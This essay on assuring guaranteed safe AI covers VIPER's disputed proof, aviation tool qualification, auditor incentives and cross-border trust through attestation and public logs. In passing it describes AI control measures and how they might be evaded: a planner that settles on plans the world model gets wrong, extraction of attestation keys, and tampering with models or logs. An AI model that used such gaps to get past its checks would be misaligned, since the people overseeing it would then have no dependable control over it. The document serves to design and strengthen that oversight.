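| Top level to block level | A partial machine-checked analysis of over 7 million steps | The final step, showing that both levels compute the same results |
| Block level to gate level | Simulation with more than 6,000 input patterns | A proof that the patterns cover every case |
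| Between the two languages used for the block level | Translation by hand | Any formal connection |

The simulation could test many combinations of inputs at once by marking some inputs "unknown". For example, a component with 32 inputs that outputs 1 only if every input is 1 has about 4.3 billion possible combinations of inputs, but as soon as one input is 0, the others make no difference. An engineer can therefore cover every combination with 33 patterns. Thirty-two of them each set a different input to 0 and mark the rest "unknown", and the last sets every input to 1. The method caught errors in the early designs that Pygott thought ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

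It works badly for arithmetic, however. Checking the carry from an n-bit addition takes roughly 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits and about 17 billion for 32. The team therefore divided the chip's arithmetic unit into eight 4-bit slices and simulated one slice. They relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the claim that eight correct slices make a correct unit.

Brock and Hunt also found gaps in the top-level specification, which no amount of work on the proof would have closed. VIPER halts if the memory fails to respond in time, but the specification had no notion of time and assumed that the memory always responds. It also left the meaning of overflow undefined. In a 4-bit version of the problem,

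0111 + 0001 = 1000

In ordinary binary, this is 7 + 1 = 8, which is correct. Under the usual convention for signed numbers, 1000 means −8, so the sum has overflowed. The specification included a formula for an overflow signal but never mentioned signed numbers, so a programmer couldn't use the specification to prove that a program added two signed numbers correctly.

The review concluded that VIPER had not been formally verified, although its designers had simulated it extensively and checked it informally. Kershaw, who wrote the foreword, conceded that the proof was incomplete but was still confident in the design because of informal arguments, simulation and tests on real chips. By then the team had repeated the gate-level check on the latest version with a better method, which confirmed everything except some comparison circuits that were too large for it. *VIPER project*, a retrospective,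 attributes most of the difficulties to the interfaces between formal languages.

VIPER was also selling badly, for reasons mostly unrelated to the proof. It was slow, customers preferred familiar chips whose bugs they already knew, and government policy barred the ministry from making its contractors use it. One defence project and a signal-control system for Australian railway crossings adopted it. In January 1991 Charter sued the ministry, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested this, but Charter went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof. Nobody had found a bug in the chips by then.

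### Would a certificate have settled it?

In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) writes that the VIPER controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". Brock and Hunt wanted complete formal specifications at every level and proofs connecting them. Others would answer that most mathematical arguments fall short of that standard, yet mathematicians still call them proofs. This is a fair point about mathematics, where any expert can check the argument for mistakes. It is a weaker defence of VIPER, because the manufacturers treated the gate-level designs as proprietary and outsiders couldn't inspect them.

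A proof certificate would have removed most of the ambiguity. If the ministry had promised a certificate for a single theorem linking the top level to the gates, Charter could have run a checker on it before signing anything. Because links in the proof were missing, the ministry could not have delivered a valid certificate. But the checker would not have detected that the specification left out the memory timeout, so Charter would still have needed reviewers like Brock and Hunt to read the specification.

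A customer buying a guaranteed AI system could avoid Charter's position with a contract that names the exact theorem, the checker and its version, and every assumption. Overselling is still a risk. Succinct Labs also claimed more in its 2025 announcement about SP1 Hypercube than the proofs supported.

NASA's reviewers found the gaps because they had no stake in VIPER's success, though they did have one in a competitor. Their company, Computational Logic, was developing its own verified microprocessor, and their report repeatedly compares VIPER unfavourably with it. A rival has a strong motive to look for faults, which is useful as long as others can check the criticisms. In this case they could, and Cullyer wrote "agreed" again and again in the margin of a draft. But the British team received the draft only in autumn 1989, when VIPER was already on the market.

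### How aviation decides how far to trust a tool

When an aircraft maker reports that a verification tool found no errors, aviation authorities routinely have to decide which other checks the report can replace.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts an industry standard called DO-178C as one way to show that an aircraft's software complies with its regulations. DO-333 supplements the standard for formal methods, and DO-330 covers software tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises all three. Darren Cofer (2015), in *Are You Qualified For This Position?*, a talk by an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, explains how they work in practice:

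1. The applicant, for example an aircraft manufacturer, classifies the software by the worst effect of a failure, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect). Level A software has to meet 71 objectives.
2. The applicant asks whether each tool needs "qualification", which is the aviation term for showing that a tool is dependable enough for its job. It does if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output.
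3. The applicant works out what an error in the tool could do and finds the required qualification level, from 1 (the strictest) to 5.
4. The applicant and, at the stricter levels, the tool's developer produce the evidence. The FAA can ask to see any of it.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its verdict replaces other work too | Tool could only miss an error |
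|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | Hazardous | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| C | Major | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the town treated an overload as hazardous, or Level B. A program that wrote the battery's control software would need qualification at level 2, because it could insert a fault. A program that only looked for faults in that software would need level 5. If the operator also relied on its results to skip some other kind of test, the requirement would rise to level 4.

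Level 5 requires surprisingly little evidence. The tool's user writes down what the tool should do and runs test cases to show that it does, and the developer doesn't have to supply anything. From level 4 upwards, the tool has to meet essentially the same objectives as safety-critical software. DO-333 also requires the underlying method to be sound, which applicants usually show by citing peer-reviewed papers, but it doesn't require a proof that the program implementing the method is sound. Cofer remarks that formal methods researchers tend to think the requirements for verification tools are much stricter than they are.

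The low bar is arguably sensible, because a tool that only looks for errors can't introduce any into the aircraft, and other checks remain in place if it misses something. Experts who met in 2015 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, warned that making qualification too expensive could do more harm than good by discouraging people from using formal tools.

This argument doesn't carry over well to guaranteed safe AI, where the verifier's result is supposed to justify letting the AI act. A level 5 test suite would probably consist of ordinary uses of the tool, so it would be unlikely to reveal faults like the three Selsam reported in Lean, which appear only when someone constructs an input to trigger them.

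The rules are also written for tools that engineers use before the aircraft flies. A gatekeeper's checker runs while the system is operating, so an aviation authority would presumably treat it as part of the aircraft's software. In a dangerous enough system, it would have to meet all the objectives for Level A. Aircraft software seems a better comparison for AI than engineering tools, and a checker of a few hundred lines would be about as easy to certify at Level A as any software could be.

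### Qualifying the checker instead of the prover

Aviation rules already require less qualification work when less software has to be trusted. Because a tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output, Cofer suggests that a company could leave its code generator unqualified and qualify a program that verifies the generated code. For Level A software, this would replace a level 1 qualification with a level 5 one. The same rule could apply to an AI prover, which would not need to be qualified if a qualified checker verified every proof.

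NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes how Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa rehearsed this approach from 2014 to 2016 by simulating the qualification of Kind 2, a model checker. A model checker searches for a reachable state of a design that breaks a requirement, or shows that there is none. For example, an engineer might use one to check that exactly one mode of a flight guidance system is active at any time.

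In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017) prepared the documents for qualifying the model checker Kind 2 itself. They then had Kind 2 write proof certificates and studied whether they could qualify only the program that checks them. They found this second approach feasible. It takes much less human effort, but the computer has to produce and check a new certificate for every claim.

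NASA funded a second study, which simulated the qualification of two other tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. These were exercises, not part of any aircraft's approval, and NASA started them because formal tools had rarely gone through qualification. The procedure is therefore well developed in theory, but it has little record of catching unsound verifiers.

DO-330 also mentions using two dissimilar tools as an alternative to ordinary qualification. According to Pothon, a working group of experts found it difficult to agree on guidance for this and dropped the proposal. Cofer asks whether either of two model checkers that check each other's answers would need qualification, and answers "Probably" on the slide. This caution looks justified, since Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes while working separately.

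### Old versions and urgent repairs

A tool is qualified only for the project in which the applicant uses it, and qualification depends on tracking the tool's version. Under the FAA's circular, a company that changes a qualified tool, or the environment it runs in, has to analyse the effects and may have to requalify the tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program verifier that is still gaining features, describes an acute tension between these requirements and rapid development. Every release that changes the tool's capabilities may need requalification, and somebody has to maintain the qualified version for as long as the product is in use, which can be decades.

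An operator who qualified one version of Lean in June 2026 and kept it would, by August, have been running a checker with publicly known ways to prove a falsehood. Installing each fix on the day of its release would have made the operator safer from those exploits, but would have meant relying on software that no authority had examined.

One solution is to run both versions and act only on proofs that both accept. As long as the new program can't interfere with the old one, a bad repair could at worst make the gatekeeper reject good plans for a while, so the authority could allow the repair immediately and examine it later.

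### What a regulator of AI could borrow

NASA got an independent opinion on VIPER by paying other experts to examine it. For a world model, a regulator could go further and keep a rival model of its own. Suppose the grid operator's model gives a worst case of 95 megawatts for the 15-megawatt battery plan. The regulator's model includes the new data centre, which raises the ceiling on demand to 120 megawatts, and gives

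120 − 0 − 15 = 105 megawatts

Even before knowing which model is right, the regulator can trace the difference of 10 megawatts to the assumption about demand, which the operator then has to defend. The comparison would cost money and require access to the operator's data, and it would fail if both models had left out the data centre. But an operator would find it much harder to lower a convenient figure unnoticed.

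Standard test cases are cheaper. VIPER's 6,000 patterns show that an auditor can have many tests and still be unsure what they cover, so the regulator should be able to explain the purpose of each case. In aviation, the applicant writes both the requirements and the tests for a level 5 tool. An AI regulator would do better to write its own cases and keep some secret, since a company could otherwise adjust its model until it passed. Some cases should be plans that the gatekeeper ought to refuse, such as releasing only 5 megawatts on a winter evening.

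Approvals for world models also need an expiry date. In aviation, a review of a tool starts when somebody changes the tool or its environment, which suits software that stays the same until an engineer edits it. But a world model can become wrong without being edited, because the system it describes can change. The operator's file would be identical before and after the data centre opened, so a rule that required review only after an edit would not trigger one.

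Before a company reuses software approved under an earlier standard, the FAA requires it to examine the software's service history and plan how to resolve any safety problems. The town's regulator could add a similar condition by asking for a list of near misses at each renewal, including any half hour in which demand came close to the model's ceiling.

Crude limits can protect people even when the model is wrong and the proof is wrong or unfinished. The VIPER chip halts if it reads an instruction it doesn't recognise or if the memory fails to respond. A later version could run in pairs that stop when their results differ, although Kershaw warned that a design fault common to both chips could make them fail together.

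In the town, the regulator might require the battery to release at least 10 megawatts between five and eight on winter evenings, whatever the model predicts. This would have stopped the 5-megawatt plan that passed because of a false assumption about the solar panels. Under the crude rule, the worst case after dark is

110 − 0 − 10 = 100 megawatts

which is exactly the line's limit. The rule uses 30 megawatt-hours every evening, often for nothing, and the regulator has to choose the 10 megawatts using some estimate of demand. But nobody could gain permission to release less than that by making the model more optimistic.

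All these methods come from an easier setting than the one guaranteed safe AI is meant for. VIPER was a small chip with a limited set of instructions, and neither it nor a flight guidance system searches for behaviour that its proof or model checker would miss. An AI planner, however, may settle on exactly the plans that the world model gets wrong.

A clean service record is therefore weaker evidence of safety for such an AI than for an aircraft component. If a component has run for ten years without a fault, that is good evidence that it will work in the eleventh. But if the town replaces its AI planner with a more capable one, the new planner may find plans that the old one never proposed. The regulator should reopen the approval whenever the operator installs a new AI, even if the checker, specification and world model stay the same.

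## Who should choose, pay and oversee the auditors?

Few regulators employ enough logicians and grid engineers to check every world model themselves, so most will depend on outside auditors. In many industries, the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, because a client who dislikes the findings can hire someone else next year. In the town with the battery, the grid operator would save money if its auditor accepted the 110-megawatt ceiling on demand, and an auditor who kept asking about the data centre might not be hired again.

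### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. It tested what happens when someone other than the audited plant chooses and pays the auditor. Highly polluting plants in the state had to submit a yearly report from an auditor they hired themselves.

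A plant could buy an audit report for as little as $200, usually less than the cost of taking the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the regulator considered the reports useless and reviewed them mainly as a formality.

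The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. About half carried on as before. For the other half, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. A technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits.
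4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits wrongly reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The changes made such false reports 80 percent less likely. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

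Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the old system's incentives caused more false reporting than a few dishonest auditors did. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

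Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But Gujarat already rotated auditors and threatened to strike them off, and neither had done much good while nobody checked the auditors' work. Better pay may not be enough either, since a study that Duflo and colleagues cite found that higher wages reduced corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals only when audits were reasonably likely.

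The lesson applies to only part of a world model. A second team can rerun a proof checker or reread an electricity meter, just as it can repeat a pollution reading, but it can't measure whether the model has left something out.

### Two failed safety checks

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In two crashes less than five months apart, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and 346 people died. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such an error in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. But Fortune (2020) reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and concluded that the result could be "catastrophic".

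Like the town's ceiling on demand, the four-second figure was an assumption that the rest of the safety argument depended on. Boeing already had evidence against it.

The FAA had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing, which critics called a conflict of interest, according to Good Morning America. But the FAA had relied on similar assumptions to Boeing's about how quickly pilots would react. After the first crash, an FAA office reviewed the certification. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) says the office's draft report concluded that Boeing had met every requirement, but implied that both organisations' assumptions were faulty. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

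Both delegation and poor oversight therefore contributed to the failure. Nobody outside Boeing both saw the awkward test result and had the job of challenging the assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

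The second case did have an independent adviser. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the official review of the accident, explains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that a hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a document setting out the evidence and arguments that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems prepared it with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review found that BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The fire hazard around the hot pipe was among them. BAE still gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ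 the impression that the work was complete and ready to sign off.

The officer who signed off the document had failed to check it carefully, according to the London Review of Books. Extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre show that the review also held QinetiQ partly responsible. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, but its advisers still failed to stop the document, which was visibly unfinished.

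A proof checker would have rejected an argument with so many missing steps. The town could apply the same rule to its world model by recording the evidence for every assumption and having the gatekeeper reject any proof that relies on an assumption marked "open". This would have flagged the Nimrod's fire hazard, but not Boeing's four-second assumption, which both the company and its regulator had treated as settled.

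OpenAI adopted safety cases for its own AI models in November 2026, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. This is an improvement because a written case gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. But the Nimrod had a written case too, so the benefit depends largely on whether OpenAI's reviewers read the evidence closely and can stop a release that the company wants.

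### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private companies and non-profits to regulate AI. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch later. The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and measure whether each regulator's clients meet them. A regulator whose clients missed them could lose its licence.

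The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they couldn't compete by being lenient, because they would then miss the government's targets. This addresses the conflict of interest well when failures are common enough to count. One town would need about 20 months of records to confirm a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 half hours. A government that pooled the records of 100 similar towns would have enough in just over six days, but it couldn't learn much about winter evenings from six days in June.

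This method doesn't work for disasters that should never happen even once. For the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge the private regulators' methods instead. The government would then need some of the expertise it had hoped to get from the market.

American legislators have taken up a similar idea, called "independent verification organisations". California's governor signed SB 813, a law on them, on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that early drafts gave developers with a certificate a defence against lawsuits, and that a later draft presumed they had taken reasonable care. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker. An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and no developer has to have one. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria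 for verifiers and the procedures for suspending them.

SB 813 lets verifiers take money from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops a company from offering a bonus for a good report, but not from hiring a more agreeable verifier the following year. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to all proposals of this kind. It also describes a pilot in Connecticut, where a state department may approve up to five verifiers whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for it.

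The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, defined as companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous models in an emergency and override some state laws on auditing, according to BillTrack50. The bill was still in committee in September, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records.

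Under an unusually strong rule in the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. It could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Under a similar rule in the town, an auditor that approved the 110-megawatt ceiling could lose its licence when the data centre opened, unless its report had mentioned the data centre. The rule would give auditors a strong reason to look for omissions, but it would also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every worry they could think of, and the operator might then overlook the serious ones.

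### Levels of assurance and government tests

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits, according to Fortune (2026). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels based on how much an audit can establish. At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor needs more confidential information and examines the whole company. At level 4, the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

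Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now, but an audit of a formal proof already comes close to level 4, because an auditor who runs a trusted checker on the certificate doesn't have to trust the company's claims about the proof. The world model depends on the operator's data and might reach only level 2. The audit report should therefore grade the proof, the model and the running system separately. Otherwise, readers might assume that the whole guarantee is as reliable as the proof.

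The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to show that high-risk AI systems meet its rules, a process called conformity assessment. Products such as medical devices need an outside assessor if the laws specific to them require one. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, suppliers of AI for safety functions in the electricity supply assess their own systems, so the company that sells the town its gatekeeper could also be the one that audits it.

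Suppliers will be able to show compliance by following technical standards, which were due in 2026. Hadfield and Clark doubt that these standards will contain enough technical detail. Under an existing international standard for managing AI, for example, companies must set objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but they can decide for themselves what "fair" or "explainable" requires. An auditor following such a standard could confirm that the grid operator reviews its world model every year without examining the model itself.

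Governments also test AI themselves. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. A team that can build and run such tests would be well qualified to look for ways around a gatekeeper, but it would need help from grid engineers to decide whether a ceiling on demand is too low.

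In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Since then, the Commerce Department has used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI has limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

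Thirty days is plenty of time to rerun a proof checker but probably not enough to audit the model of a national grid. Secrecy is also a problem. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Some tests have to stay secret so that nobody can prepare for them, but an insurer or a hospital can't rely on a pass without knowing what the test was meant to show.

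### Skill, access and liability

The town needs logicians for the checker, grid engineers for the world model, and security specialists to test whether the running system matches the proof. California's criteria for verifiers include enough technical expertise to assess AI, but a firm that is good at testing chatbots may know nothing about power lines. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia or hire subcontractors, and one or the other seems unavoidable here.

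The three groups also need different kinds of access. Logicians can do most of their work with the checker's source code and some certificates. Security specialists need to visit the control room. The grid engineers need the most, including meter readings, reports of near misses and applications for new connections. They would probably find the data centre in those applications. They should also see internal tests that went badly, since Boeing's ten-second result was the sort of evidence an auditor needs.

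Much of this information would help someone attack the grid. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, and publishing a shortened report for everyone else.

Suing auditors after an accident gives them only a weak incentive to be careful. Suppose an auditor can save £60,000 by cutting corners, and doing so adds a 2 percent chance of a blackout that costs £50 million. The expected harm is

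0.02 × £50,000,000 = £1,000,000

But if the audit firm has only £2 million, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most

0.02 × £2,000,000 = £40,000

The firm comes out ahead by cutting corners, even if the courts always hold it responsible.

The Institute for Law and AI would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a system to be safe. This would help with accidents that insurers can afford to cover. But insurers can't see how their customers govern AI or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Insurers would therefore still need auditors, but would have more reason than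 the audited companies to want strict ones.

Financial auditing offers one model for overseeing auditors. Since 2002 an American non-profit body has decided who may audit public companies, investigated auditors and imposed fines. But companies still hire their own auditors. Congress declined to make them change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had asked it to. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

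### An arrangement for the town

The arrangement described here combines parts of the Gujarat experiment, the American proposals and AVERI's recommendations, and nobody has tried the combination.

| Task | Who does it | Who pays | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer for the whole guarantee | Grid operator | Electricity customers | Energy regulator |
| Audit the checker | Logicians who didn't write it | Central fund | Energy regulator |
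| Audit the world model | Grid engineers from another region | Central fund | Energy regulator |
| Audit the running system | Security specialists | Central fund | Energy regulator |
| Repeat some of the audits | A separate technical agency | Central fund | National audit office |
| Set the limit on overloads | Town council | Taxpayers | Voters |
| Assign auditors and approve the system | Energy regulator | Central fund | Legislature |

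Every grid operator in the country pays into the central fund according to its size, so an audit's result doesn't change what an operator pays. The regulator picks each team at random from a licensed list and pays it a flat fee. A team stays for three years at most, and the three audits change teams in different years so that at least one team always knows the system. Auditors can't take a job with the operator or the AI's developer for two years after they finish.

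**Checking the auditors.** As in Gujarat, the technical agency repeats a fifth of the work without warning. Suppose an auditor could gain £10,000 from a false report, perhaps through a secret payment. With a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the report is worth filing unless the penalty is more than

£10,000 ÷ 0.2 = £50,000

Losing a licence could easily cost an auditor that much if the flat fees are generous. Each team would also carry insurance, and its premium would depend on its record.

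The agency can test the auditors' judgment by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. In the town, the agency could give the auditors a copy of the world model with ten altered assumptions and require them to find at least five. A careful team that finds each error with probability 80 percent would pass more than 99 percent of the time, while a careless one that finds each with probability 10 percent would pass about once in 600 attempts. Some alterations should be omissions, such as removing a factory from the model.

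Anyone can earn a reward by showing that the guarantee is wrong. If someone submits a false proof that the gatekeeper accepts, the regulator can confirm the error by running the checkers, and the reward can be paid the same day. Claims that the world model is wrong take longer to judge. For instance, a resident might send in a data centre's planning application, and the regulator would have to ask the operator how much power the building will use. People who worked on the system can't claim rewards, because they could plant a fault and report it later.

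**Withdrawing approval.** Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. The town's approval would therefore lapse if demand went above the model's ceiling, or if somebody found a false proof that the gatekeeper accepts. The regulator could also withdraw it after a bad audit. In each case the battery would switch to its backup rule until the operator fixed the problem.

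The backup rule would drain the battery within hours, so the operator would need people who can write battery plans by hand, and they should practise regularly. If the town can't manage without the AI, the regulator will hesitate to switch it off, and the operator will know that.

### Where the arrangement could fail

The most obvious problem is a shortage of auditors. Few people can examine a proof checker, and many of them work for AI companies or may want to. If the licensed list contains only three teams, random assignment achieves little, and the two-year ban on moving to industry could make the list shorter. Auditors might use AI for more of the work, but they would probably use the same few models as the builders and could miss the same errors.

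Three audits, repeated checks and a reward fund might also cost one town more than the battery saves. Sharing the central fund among many towns would help, especially if they used the same checker and similar models, but one mistake could then affect all of them.

Planted errors test only for the kinds of mistake the agency thinks of. An agency unaware of a new data centre, for example, couldn't test whether auditors notice it. The rewards partly make up for this, because they reach people outside the profession who know different things. But people can claim a reward only for what they can see, and the operator may be the only one with the relevant records.

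Having more auditors could also make each less careful. On the Nimrod, BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ all had some responsibility for the safety case, and each could assume that another had dealt with the details. Making the operator answer for the whole guarantee reduces this danger. Requiring each team to sign a list of what it checked and what it assumed would also help, because the regulator could then look for assumptions that no team had checked.

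The energy regulator has a great deal of power over the auditors, since it chooses them, pays them and can remove them. A government that wants to attract AI companies could appoint a lenient regulator, and the auditors would soon learn what kind of report it prefers. Publishing the audit reports and giving the repeat checks to an agency that answers to the national audit office would both make such leniency easier to detect. But if the government, the regulator and the operator all want the AI to keep running, the auditors may have nobody to complain to except the public.

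## How can parties that distrust each other rely on the same proof?

Suppose the town's power line crosses a border, and an overload would also black out a city on the other side. The neighbouring government has little reason to trust auditors whom the town's regulator licenses and pays. The town could send that government the certificate for every battery plan, but the government would still have to ask, as Andrew Dickson does, how anyone knows that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

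Dickson's question covers several separate problems, and each has its own tool:

| What the neighbour has to establish | Tool | What it still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is valid | A checker of its own choice | That checker and the axioms |
| The proof is about this software | Hashes and reproducible builds | The compiler |
| This software is running | Remote attestation | The chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its keys |
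| The hardware runs the software correctly | Tamper-evident enclosures and random inspections | Whoever designed the enclosure and watched the factory |
| The sensors are accurate | Its own sensors | Its own engineers |

Checking the proof is the easiest part. The neighbour can write its own checker and run it on its own computer, so the two governments can rely on one certificate without agreeing on a checker. The other rows are harder because they concern a machine that the town controls.

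### From the proof to the machine

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 256 bits long. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files that have the same hash. If the certificate includes the hash of the battery software, the neighbour can compare it with the hash of the software the town has installed.

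If the proof concerns source code, the neighbour also has to check that the compiled program came from that code. This is easy if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always compiles to the same bytes, because the neighbour can compile the code and compare the result with the town's. The neighbour should also test the compiler by Wheeler's method, because an altered compiler would insert the same backdoor into both copies.

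The neighbour can't stand next to the battery all day, so it needs remote attestation to find out what is running:

1. The neighbour sends the machine a new random number.
2. A protected part of the machine's chip computes the hash of the software that the machine has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key from its manufacturer.
4. The neighbour checks the signature, and compares the hash with the one in the certificate.

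The random number stops the town from replaying an old answer. But the manufacturer could sign a false answer, and so could anyone who extracted the key. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory, could expose such keys. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine, which the town has.

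Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a stronger protection called flexHEG. They would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which handles everything going in or out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its signing key and could no longer sign anything. They designed flexHEG mainly for agreements about how states train and use AI, but a guarantee processor could presumably also act as a gatekeeper, releasing only plans with a valid certificate.

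Ammann answers Dickson partly by pointing to flexHEG, but this isn't an independent endorsement, because he and Dalrymple are two of its four authors. All four expect that it could take several years to reach a very high standard of physical security and develop the software for checking claims, and that early versions may have to compromise on security. They also suggest that the devices could stop working unless someone installs an update every three months or so. Updates would fix security faults, but each one would change the software's hash, so the neighbour would need a new proof or evidence that the old one still applied.

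None of this helps if the software receives false readings. If the town connected the data centre on the wrong side of the demand meter, the attestation would be correct and the line could still overload. The neighbour could cheaply monitor the line itself by installing its own meter at the border. This meter would detect an overload only after it had begun, but it would also create a record that the town couldn't edit.

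### Public logs

The town could satisfy the neighbour today and quietly change the world model tomorrow, or show the neighbour a cautious model while the gatekeeper used a more convenient one. Both tricks are harder with a transparency log, which is a public list that people can add to but can't alter without others noticing. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose certificates issued without the website owner's knowledge.

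In a simple version, each new entry has a hash computed from the entry and the hash before it:

new hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

If the town altered the third entry, its hash and every later one would change, and anyone who had saved a recent hash would notice. Real logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a list of a million entries contains a particular entry.

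The gatekeeper would reject any proof whose model or specification wasn't in the log. The neighbour would then see that the ceiling on demand had gone from 120 megawatts back to 110, and could ask why. But the log's operator could show each government a different version. The governments therefore have to compare their latest hashes directly, or have several independent organisations sign them.

### Checking a proof without seeing the system

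The town may not want to show the neighbour its software, because the vendor has trade secrets and the details could help someone attack the grid. With a zero-knowledge proof, the town can convince the neighbour that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The town begins by publishing a commitment to the software, which hides the contents and prevents the town from swapping them later. An ordinary hash wouldn't hide enough, because if the neighbour knew the whole file except for one number, it could try every possible value until the hash matched. The town prevents this by mixing a long random number into the commitment.

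Next, the town has to turn its claim into algebra. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, describes a simple way to do this, in which a true statement becomes zero and a false one becomes a positive number:

- "a = b" becomes (a − b)².
- "A and B" becomes A + B, which is zero only if both are zero.
- "A or B" becomes A × B, which is zero if either is zero.

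For example, the town's claim that the worst-case load is 110 − 0 − 15 megawatts becomes (load − 95)². This equals zero if the load is 95, but if someone enters 85, it equals 100 and the claim fails.

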